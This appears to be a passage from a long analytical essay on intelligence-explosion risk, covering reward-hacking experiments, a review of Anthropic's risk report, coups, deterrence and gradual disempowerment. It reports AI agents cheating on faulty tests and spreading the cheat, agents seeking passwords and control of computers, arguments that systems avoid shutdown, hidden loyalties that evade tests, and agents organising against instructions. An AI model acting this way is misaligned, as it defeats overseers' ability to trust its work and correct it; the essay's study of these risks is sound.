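The Hugging Face agents cheated together, but it is hard to determine afterward how much they influenced one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the test and told agents to say so if they could not complete the task.

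When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, and 4 per cent among those that could see only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Bad behaviour can therefore spread even when an overseer judges almost every piece of work correctly, if other agents can still see the rejected work.

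Some results are more reassuring. In one experiment, two warnings from honest agents nearly eliminated the cheating, although a warning helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time, so differences in training may matter a great deal.

It is also unclear whether the habit would last. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

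The experiments support the idea that a fault can spread through an AI workforce, but they do not show that one generation of models would pass it on to the next. Vaid used models whose training was already complete, so they learned nothing permanent from what they saw, and he leaves open whether training on such cheats would have a lasting effect. He planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems of one type. A far more capable system might be better at recognising and reporting a faulty test, or at cheating without leaving evidence for a reviewer.

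### Why the present risk may be low

Despite these incidents, Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR staff reviewed this conclusion in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess is that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. The reviewers gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

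The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Non-public examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will not stay low as they improve. Good safeguards might work on the next model too, but AI researchers are trying to make models more capable. An intelligence explosion could make them so capable within months that weakness no longer limits the risk. The review shows only that Anthropic would need a different argument for the safety of more capable models, not that those models would be dangerous.

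Anthropic's own claims were weakest for the fault that matters most to the six premises, which is undetected, severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers it very unlikely that its models have this fault, but says that if they did, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. It also lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

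### Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that more capable AI systems would try to take over. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that such fears confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans often want to dominate one another because they are products of natural selection, a competitive process. Engineers design AI for their own purposes, so a very intelligent system need not want power.

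This was one subject of a public dispute in autumn 2026. Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario in which a superintelligence exterminates humanity, challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined and replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. He returned to the subject at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published in the magazine *Quillette* in November.

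Pinker is right that intelligence does not imply a desire for power. The usual reply, known as instrumental convergence, is that power is useful for almost any goal. A system whose only goal is to finish a task has reason to get more computing power and to avoid being shut down, since it can't finish if someone turns it off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description fairly well. Nobody had given them a drive to dominate, but they still sought passwords and control of other people's computers because these seemed useful for passing a test.

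Their behaviour also gives Pinker some support. The leading agent abandoned the attack when it stopped being useful, which suggests that it did not seek power in general. The danger from more capable systems may depend on how limited their goals are and how strongly they accept human limits on how they pursue them. Companies try to train both into their models, but they do not write a model's goals directly. They reward good results, and a model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what the scores were meant to measure.

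Much of the exchange is about what intelligence is. Pinker objects to treating it as a quantity that can rise until it approaches omniscience. He thinks every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument requires only that this kind of improvement continue past the human level. He adds that models, like people, tend to be better at other mental tasks when they are better at one. He also says Pinker has repeatedly doubted improvements that then happened.

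Alexander's case is stronger on this point, since loss of control does not require omniscience. A system that was only moderately good at physics could still be superhuman at breaking into computers, where experiments are quick and cheap. But while his examples show that AI gets more capable and that forecasts of its abilities have been wrong, they do not show that Pinker is wrong about its motives.

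Alexander and Pinker also disagree about whether to put a number on the risk. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). Robbins notes that both men still agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

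### Whether safety research could keep pace

Some evidence supports Chan and colleagues' hope that AI could speed up safety research too. In an Anthropic project, AI agents found better solutions than human experts to weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to do its best work. Researchers use this problem as a small-scale version of people supervising superhuman AI.

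Lermen expects AI to speed up capability research much more than safety research. Developers can score a model on programming or mathematics, and a model cannot easily fake a high score on a well-made test. The best models solved about 20 per cent of the problems on one standard programming test in 2024, and more than 85 per cent by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction have no comparable score, and a deceptive model might do well on any test of them. Some safety problems are also conceptual, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions in an emergency.

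The weak-to-strong result is consistent with this view, because the agents had a measurable target. It suggests that AI could make rapid progress on the parts of safety research that researchers can score. The parts they cannot score might then delay the rest.

Suppose that building the next level of AI and making it safe would each take four years at today's pace. If an intelligence explosion makes both kinds of research twelve times faster, both finish in four months and safety is no further behind than before. But if a fifth of the safety work still needs people working at their present speed, that fifth alone takes almost ten months. Capability research would then finish about six months before safety research.

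A developer could wait those six months, but at twelve times today's pace it would give up nearly six years' worth of progress, and a rival that carried on would gain that much ground. The developer would also have to know that the safety work was unfinished, which is difficult if AI systems did most of it and people cannot tell good results from results that only look good.

If capability research depends on people as much as safety research does, it too could go no more than five times faster, and safety research might keep up. The pessimistic case therefore holds only if people are more essential to safety research than to capability research. So far, the evidence for that is mostly Lermen's point about measurement.

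Developers could also devote more of their AI workforce to safety. That would help with the work AI can do, but not with the fifth that needs people. Outsiders cannot easily find out how much effort developers currently put into safety. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was meant to verify how much compute the company uses for safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped partway through.

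## The argument that checks on power would fail

Even if AI systems obeyed every instruction, an intelligence explosion could give too much power to whoever instructed them. According to Chan and colleagues, checks on power "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A court can stop a ministry, for example, because judges can understand what the ministry is doing and rule before it has finished. Companies can copy a competitor's product, and states can match a rival's weapon. All of these checks depend on people noticing what a powerful actor is doing, understanding it and responding in time. An actor with far better AI than anyone else might make plans that others could not understand, or complete them before others could respond.

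The word "only" makes the premise too strong. A country with a few well-hidden nuclear missiles can deter a much cleverer enemy, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without out-thinking the general who gave the order. To overcome these checks, an actor would need a lead so large that even nuclear weapons no longer deterred it, or a way to manage without the people who might refuse. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could help with both. In either case, the danger is people using AI to take power, rather than AI systems taking it for themselves.

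### How a small lead could become decisive

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and automation then makes its research ten times faster. The rival continues at today's pace, so it needs six months to reach the point where the leader's acceleration began. In those six months the leader makes five years' worth of progress at today's pace, so its lead grows from six months to five years. For a sense of scale, five years before Chan and colleagues published their paper, the best-known language model was GPT-3.

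The result depends heavily on how fast the rival moves. If the leader works at L times today's pace and the rival at R times, the gap after six months, in years of progress at today's pace, is

gap = 0.5 + 0.5 × (L − R)

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | Today's | 5 years |
| 10 times today's | 5 times today's | 3 years |
| 10 times today's | 10 times today's | 6 months |
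| Twice today's | Today's | 1 year |

The gap would therefore reach five years only if the rival had not sped up at all. That is unlikely among the leading companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both automating their research. It is more plausible for a country whose companies lack the chips to run large numbers of AI researchers.

The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If a spy copied the leader's newest model three months into the explosion, the gap would close almost at once, however fast the leader had been going. A rival with fewer chips would then fall behind again. At half the leader's speed, it would fall five years behind over the following year, unless it stole a second model. Rivals also get ideas from published research and departing employees, but a leader that expected an explosion would have a strong reason to stop publishing.

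Even a five-year lead may not last. If the rival's research speeds up tenfold six months after the leader's does, the rival goes through the same stages half a year behind. Once the leader's progress slows, for any of the reasons that might end an explosion, the rival catches up within about six months. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, perhaps by disabling the rival's research.

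The argument also requires better AI to produce better weapons or defences. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. This is the most plausible case because cyberattacks consist mostly of software. New missiles and drones need factories, and the need to build them would slow the leader much as it slows the spread of technology through the economy. A RAND study of American strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, lists whether anyone can gain a decisive lead as one of five main uncertainties. RAND notes that if AI spreads too widely for anyone to gain such a lead, nobody will be able to use it to dictate terms to the world.

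### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A president who gives an unlawful order needs other people to carry it out. Lawyers have to approve it, officials have to pass it on, and soldiers or police have to act. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing or of telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate and keep quiet is about 0.6 per cent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance that the other ten all do so is about 60 per cent. Real people do not decide independently, since plotters choose supporters they trust, and one refusal can encourage others. A single refusal may also fail to stop the plot. But the number of people who must cooperate clearly matters,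 and automation reduces it.

The Forethought study *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to replace this cooperation. A head of government might openly staff the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. He could present this as a way to save money or respond faster to threats, and much of it might be lawful. The check on his power would disappear gradually as people left and AI systems took over their jobs.

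AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A system might seem to serve an army or a ministry while serving someone who had access to its training. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, just as a misaligned system could pass on its own aims. Davidson and his co-authors point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, so a plotter might need to corrupt only a small part of a country's military AI. Tests could easily miss a hidden loyalty, as they missed the deliberate misalignment of Hacker-Opus.

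Their other route is exclusive access. The executives of a leading developer, or officials who work closely with it, could use its best systems for hacking, planning and persuasion before anyone else had anything similar. An intelligence explosion matters most for this route because it makes a few months of exclusive use far more valuable. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. One per cent of them would give a small group 200,000 skilled assistants, whose work might look like a small item in the company's computing bill.

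All three routes are hypothetical, and nobody has yet attempted such a coup. It is also easier to imagine AI replacing office workers than soldiers. General-purpose robots are still clumsy, so anyone occupying a capital will need human soldiers for some years.

AI could be a better check on power than people are. A developer could train its models to refuse to help with a coup. Such a model would refuse every time, and it would have no family or career that anyone could threaten. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, perhaps in an afternoon, and nobody could do that to a hundred thousand soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several parties access to the same capabilities.

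### AI in the executive branch

Legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) make a similar argument about the US president in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. They expect AI to strengthen the president at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy prevents it. Winter also co-wrote the paper on the intelligence explosion, so the two works are not independent.

They call AI "a centralizing technology". The largest source of wealth today is people's skills, which no government can gather in one place. A government could control data centres and trained models much more easily. The president can also act alone, while members of Congress must first agree among themselves.

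An official who refuses to break the law has legal protection from dismissal, and one who obeys an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. AI systems have neither incentive, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to build them for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. AI systems would also keep secrets by design. Employees revealed the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, so officials who wanted to hide something might give the work to AI.

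Speed could weaken the courts in particular. A judge can order an agency to stop something that will take months, but if AI completes it in an afternoon, the people harmed can only seek compensation. That is hard to win from the federal government, and they may not know whom to sue. If an AI system hacked a politician's email, for instance, it might leave no evidence connecting the attack to a government office.

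O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose AI in government, and some of them want it to have a large role. They ask whether developers could build government AI that automatically complies with court orders or reports abuses to Congress, and whether better AI tools could help judges keep up. These are still research questions.

Much of this could happen without an intelligence explosion. In a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, Rozenshtein argued that the mechanisms that expand presidential control don't require superintelligence or even human-level AI. An explosion would mainly add time pressure, because Congress might have months instead of years to write the rules.

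However, governments adopt software slowly, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. If AI made five years of progress in six months, most agencies would still be buying and testing the previous systems. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the automation of state functions to reduce the need for human cooperation only "in the longer run". But a few senior officials with direct access to a developer's best models would not have to wait for their agencies.

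### Why a rival might attack first

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the prospect of a decisive lead in AI could start a war before anyone achieves it. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. Even a tenfold acceleration would fit ten years of AI development into one.

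A state that expects its rival to reach that position can still do damage now but may soon be unable to. The rival may promise to leave it alone, but nothing would make the rival keep that promise once it had no one to fear. So the weaker state has a reason to attack early, even if it has no other quarrel with its rival.

Suppose a state's leaders see a 30 per cent chance of subjugation, which they consider ten times as bad as a limited war. The expected harm from waiting then equals that of three limited wars, so starting one looks worthwhile if it has more than a one in three chance of preventing subjugation. This calculation depends on what the leaders believe, so they might attack to prevent an intelligence explosion that was never going to happen, or ignore a real one because they thought it was hype.

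Hendrycks and colleagues hope to turn this danger into a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Any state that bid aggressively for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make those threats stable and predictable.

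The name was chosen to recall the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison is weak. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim knows where it came from, and retaliation almost certainly succeeds. AI progress is gradual, often happens out of sight, and offers no obvious moment to respond. Sabotage might also achieve little if the developer rebuilt its data centre or moved the work elsewhere.

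The saboteur would also have to fear retaliation. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

In a comment beneath the article, a defender of the scheme replies that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research would be a recognisable trigger. Such a project would probably run for months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. But Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents at work in August 2026, while people still led most of its research. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from outside when such help had become full automation. A software-driven explosion would also run on chips the developer already had, so satellite images would show no new construction.

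Wildeford and Delaney's objections are good reasons not to rely on sabotage as a check, but they give much less reason to dismiss the danger of war. Leaders who overestimated their chances of success might attack anyway, and could end up at war with a rival that was still ahead.

### How far behind the others are

Nobody gains a decisive lead if others stay close behind, and so far they have. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

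Four months is not long, and the weaker models are useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. An opposition party, a newspaper or a small country could use such models to examine what a more powerful actor was doing.

The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. These comparisons also leave out any stronger models that the leading companies use internally before release.

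An explosion would make the same delay much more serious. If the leaders moved ten times faster and everyone else kept today's pace, a four-month lag would grow to three years and four months. If the true lag is nearly eight months, it would grow to more than six years. Developers of open models may also learn from the leading models' answers, and a company that kept its best models to itself during an explosion would cut off that help. The present lag therefore shows that AI spreads quickly at today's pace and with today's release practices, but it is weaker evidence about an explosion.

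Access to a model also doesn't provide the chips needed to run millions of copies of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, as well as keeping leading models available to many parties. This would do more to keep power balanced than open models alone. But wide access also helps people who want to do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues worry as much about AI helping terrorists hack or design viruses as about dominance by one state.

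New abilities could also help defenders more than attackers, in which case AI progress would make it harder to dominate others. Chan and colleagues accept this possibility, but Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours attack. Viruses spread by themselves, for example, while people have to manufacture vaccines and deliver them to each recipient.

A state can still preserve the balance of power with its rivals without being able to win a war, as long as it keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. Wildeford and Delaney think states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate, even against a rival with better AI. If so, a five-year lead in AI might bring great wealth and influence without letting one nuclear power dictate to another. Nuclear deterrence would not protect the many countries without nuclear weapons, or citizens whose own government held the lead.

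### The US government and Anthropic

A government can also restrain a developer directly, as the US government did twice to Anthropic in 2026. The longer of the two disputes is about how the military may use Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

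When negotiations failed, the Pentagon used two separate laws to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and bars defence contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other two to one on 25 September.

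The other restriction was on releases. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before their public release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and did not allow them back until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted.

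These actions are a check on the companies. Anthropic had some of the best AI in the world and still could not keep its own products on sale, which offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that a chief executive will use AI to escape the law. But the orders restricted customers and releases, and an intelligence explosion would begin inside a company, with models it had not released. A developer could therefore obey every order and still automate its research.

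The same actions also concentrate power in the executive branch, because officials acted with few published rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework for leading models in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the result as "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", although it agrees with Anthropic that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. Critics with different politics have made similar complaints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the supposedly voluntary programme is involuntary in practice.

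Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse its power by slowing research at every company except one it favours. The June measures do not prove this happened, since they affected both Anthropic and OpenAI. But when the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from a favour or a punishment. The government's early access to models could also become exclusive access. Lawfare reports that the order asks companies to give the government their models up to 30 days before release. If AI progress were ten times faster, a 30-day lead would equal about ten months of progress at today's pace.

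The Pentagon dispute is harder to judge because each side was resisting a real concentration of power. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has good reason not to depend on software whose behaviour a private company can change, and a hidden loyalty would be the extreme case. But Anthropic was asking for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, work in which human refusals matter most. If the government can punish a supplier for seeking such limits, other suppliers will be less likely to ask for them.

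A better test of whether the government's actions are a check is whether anyone can check the government. The courts have partly done so, ruling once for each side. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, which is the losing side's account, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need to show hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

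Morse wrote on 20 November, eight weeks after the ruling. Eight weeks is quick for a court, but in an explosion at ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it now does in about 18 months. The judges might end up ruling on models that neither side still used.

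## Whether the speed matters or only advanced AI itself

Most of what people hope for and fear from an intelligence explosion would come from the superintelligence it produced. New medicines, AI systems beyond human control and armies that never disobey could all arrive even if superintelligence took decades to develop. One can therefore object that Chan and colleagues rank the wrong thing, because superintelligence is the development that matters and an explosion is only one route to it.

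Writers often don't distinguish the effects of advanced AI from the effects of how quickly it develops. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three predictions: AI will soon automate its own development, this will quickly lead to systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world shortly after they arrive. If the perspective is true, he writes, it is "perhaps the most important truth in the history of humanity". But he points out that each prediction combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. The predictions could be right about the direction but wrong about the speed.

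### Two years or twenty

Two hypothetical worlds start with today's AI and end with superintelligent systems that have the same abilities. In the fast world, an intelligence explosion produces this progress in two years, while in the slow world it takes twenty.

Whether AI advances quickly or slowly, it can eventually do the same science, design the same weapons and replace the same workers. Developers still have to control systems more capable than themselves, and a president who commands those systems still depends less on soldiers who might refuse an order. Speed mostly affects what can be done in the time available.

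| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections on the way | One at most | Five |
| Time for a ten-year drug trial | No | Yes |
| Share of the path between quarterly model releases | 12.5 per cent | 1.25 per cent |
| Share of the path covered in four months, the recent lag of open models | A sixth | A sixtieth |

Ord considers larger jumps between releases dangerous in themselves, because society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Developers could shrink the jumps by releasing models more often, but people would still have only weeks to study each one.

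Researchers have long argued about the speed of *takeoff*, an older name for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the view of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and he thinks it will double within four years before it ever doubles within one. He reasons that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could have built a slightly less remarkable one earlier. A slow takeoff would give visible warning, and time to test weaker systems and involve governments. This is only partly reassuring, because it would also leave the outcome to ordinary politics and competition among many actors.

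Speed also has a large benefit. About 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die in the 18 years between the arrival of superintelligence in the fast world and its arrival in the slow one. If the medicine it made possible could have saved a tenth of them, over 100 million people would die because of the delay. Clinical trials would take up some of those 18 years in either world, but anyone who thinks the speed is unimportant has to dismiss this benefit as well as the dangers.

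The comparison assumes that the systems have the same abilities in both worlds, but their aims could differ. Eighteen more years of safety research might produce systems that accept correction, so AI in the slow world could be better as well as arrive later.

### Smith's objection

The economics blogger Noah Smith increasingly doubts that discussions of AI safety should focus on an intelligence explosion, which he thinks may be "the wrong frame". Almost every such discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improving AI is near and whether developers should slow down to prevent an explosion.

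Smith's main worry is about biology. In *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026), he imagines an angry teenager in 2029 who uses an AI model to create a deadly virus. The model is some way behind the best of its day, and someone has disabled its safeguards. Smith calls it "well-aligned" because it does exactly what the teenager asks. The story involves no intelligence explosion, no superintelligence and no AI system with aims of its own. Slowing the leading developers would not prevent such an attack if good enough models were already in circulation.

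Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, call the threat of biological weapons made with AI's help "the most pressing and important issue facing our species right now". Naam thinks the feedback loop in AI research is much too weak to sustain itself, so his concern does not come from expecting an intelligence explosion. Programmers can repair software until it is very hard to attack, but nobody understands the human body well enough to protect it in the same way. Smith and Naam conclude that better vaccines and cleaner indoor air will not be enough, and that governments also have to stop people from making these weapons. They want governments to plan for what AI will be able to do by the time society has working defences, rather than for what it can do today.

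They expect biologists to underestimate AI, as other experts have. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably not prove the Riemann hypothesis until 2050, and the proof came weeks later. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert thought AI would match a team of top virologists on laboratory troubleshooting tests in 2030, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding prediction record) said 2034. AI had already matched such a team on these tests by April 2025.

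These are striking misses, but answering questions about laboratory problems is much easier than doing the work, and an attacker would still need materials and practical skill. Biologists disagree about the risk. Sam Rodriques argued in September that people badly misjudge the risk from AI-designed viruses and that the medical benefits will be much larger. Kevin Esvelt of MIT responded by asking his colleagues not to claim confidently that nothing biological could bring down civilisation.

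Smith shows that AI could cause a historic catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, which weakens any claim that all the danger comes from the explosion. This does not make an explosion less dangerous, because a world with one would have the same teenager and, before long, better models.

### Losing influence step by step

Smith's example is a sudden disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could also permanently lose control through small steps, even if AI's abilities never jump and no AI system plots to take over.

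According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But they think it matters more that these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of GDP. A government that depends on taxes from people's work has a strong reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If its revenue came from the profits of AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to care what citizens wanted.

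Every step towards that point could make sense to whoever took it. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers will beat one that waits for a manager to decide. Employers have to pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for people but not for AI systems. Students stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. Companies that profit from the change can then spend money to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to slow the change down.

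Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment, which is worse. In the relative version, for example, the economy might grow 100-fold while the share of spending under human control fell from nearly all to 5 per cent. People would be about five times as rich but would have little say in what the economy did. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford the necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction even if each AI system did what its developers intended. They also think nobody has a plausible, concrete plan to prevent it.

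If this argument is right, the slow world's extra 18 years do not guarantee safety, because warning helps only people who still have the power to act on it. But the argument holds only if the process continues for a long time, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress is never interrupted. A recession, a war or a popular ban could interrupt it, and such events are more likely over twenty years than over two.

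Countries with large oil revenues are a partial test of Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning. Many of their governments give citizens little say, which fits that reasoning. Norway is an exception, and it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Strong institutions may therefore survive the arrival of advanced AI if people build them beforehand, which makes the time available to build them more important.

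### Many agents and people

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* by three researchers on a Google team, rejects the usual picture of an intelligence explosion for another reason. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They use "intelligence explosion" for any great leap in intelligence, however long it takes, and argue that the earlier leaps were social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language allowed each generation to build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to plan further ahead than any of their members. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand what they did for the economy.

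Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI models. They and other researchers studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that the models' written reasoning resembled a debate between people with different views. Strengthening the debate improved the answers. The developers had not trained the models to reason this way. Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next leap to come from intelligence "growing like a city", as billions of people work with an even larger number of AI agents in constantly changing groups.

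Evans and colleagues also want a different approach to safety. They think developers' main method now, correcting a model's behaviour much as a parent corrects a child, cannot work for billions of agents. They propose institutions with fixed roles, like a courtroom, which works no matter who the judge is. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, while a court's AI checks the systems that ministers use. Evans and colleagues fear that worrying about one runaway mind leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist".

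This is a good objection to the idea of a single mind, but Chan and colleagues do not rely on that idea. Twenty million AI researchers dividing up the work would be a society of agents, and they could still fit years of progress into months. Evans and colleagues say people will remain part of these societies, but they do not explain why companies would keep people in AI research once agents could do it better. Agents can also organise against their instructions, as about 1,200 of them did before the attack on Hugging Face.

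Their account may even strengthen the case that speed matters. Courts and bureaucracies developed over many generations, mostly by trial and error. If safety depends on building similar institutions for AI agents, two years is very little time to do it.

### When defences need factories and clinics

An intelligence explosion would speed up some things more than others, and some of its dangers come from that difference. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses would spread by themselves, while vaccines would still need factories and clinics. They think defence is more likely to keep up with attack in cybersecurity, where both consist largely of software. Someone would still have to install the software fixes, however. The order in which abilities arrive also matters, since models that can help with biological weapons might come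 before good safeguards against misuse.

Whether speed makes this much worse depends on how soon the dangerous ability arrives. Suppose a country starts building defences against engineered pandemics today, including stockpiles of protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in public buildings, and needs six years to finish. Suppose also that AI advances at a steady pace toward superintelligence. The table shows how long the country would be exposed.

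| Point on the path where AI becomes dangerous | Slow world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of the way | Danger after 1 year, then 5 years exposed | Danger after 5 weeks, then 5.9 years exposed |
| 50 per cent of the way | Danger after 10 years, no exposure | Danger after 1 year, then 5 years exposed |

If the danger is close, Smith is nearly right, because an explosion adds only about 11 months to five years of exposure. If it is halfway along the path, the explosion causes all the exposure. AI's results on the virology tests are some evidence that at least part of the ability is close or already here.

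AI could also help build the defences. If it cut the work from six years to three, the fast world's exposure in the second case would fall from five years to two. Superintelligence would arrive at the end of the second year and might find a quicker form of protection, if people could trust it and no disaster had already happened.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

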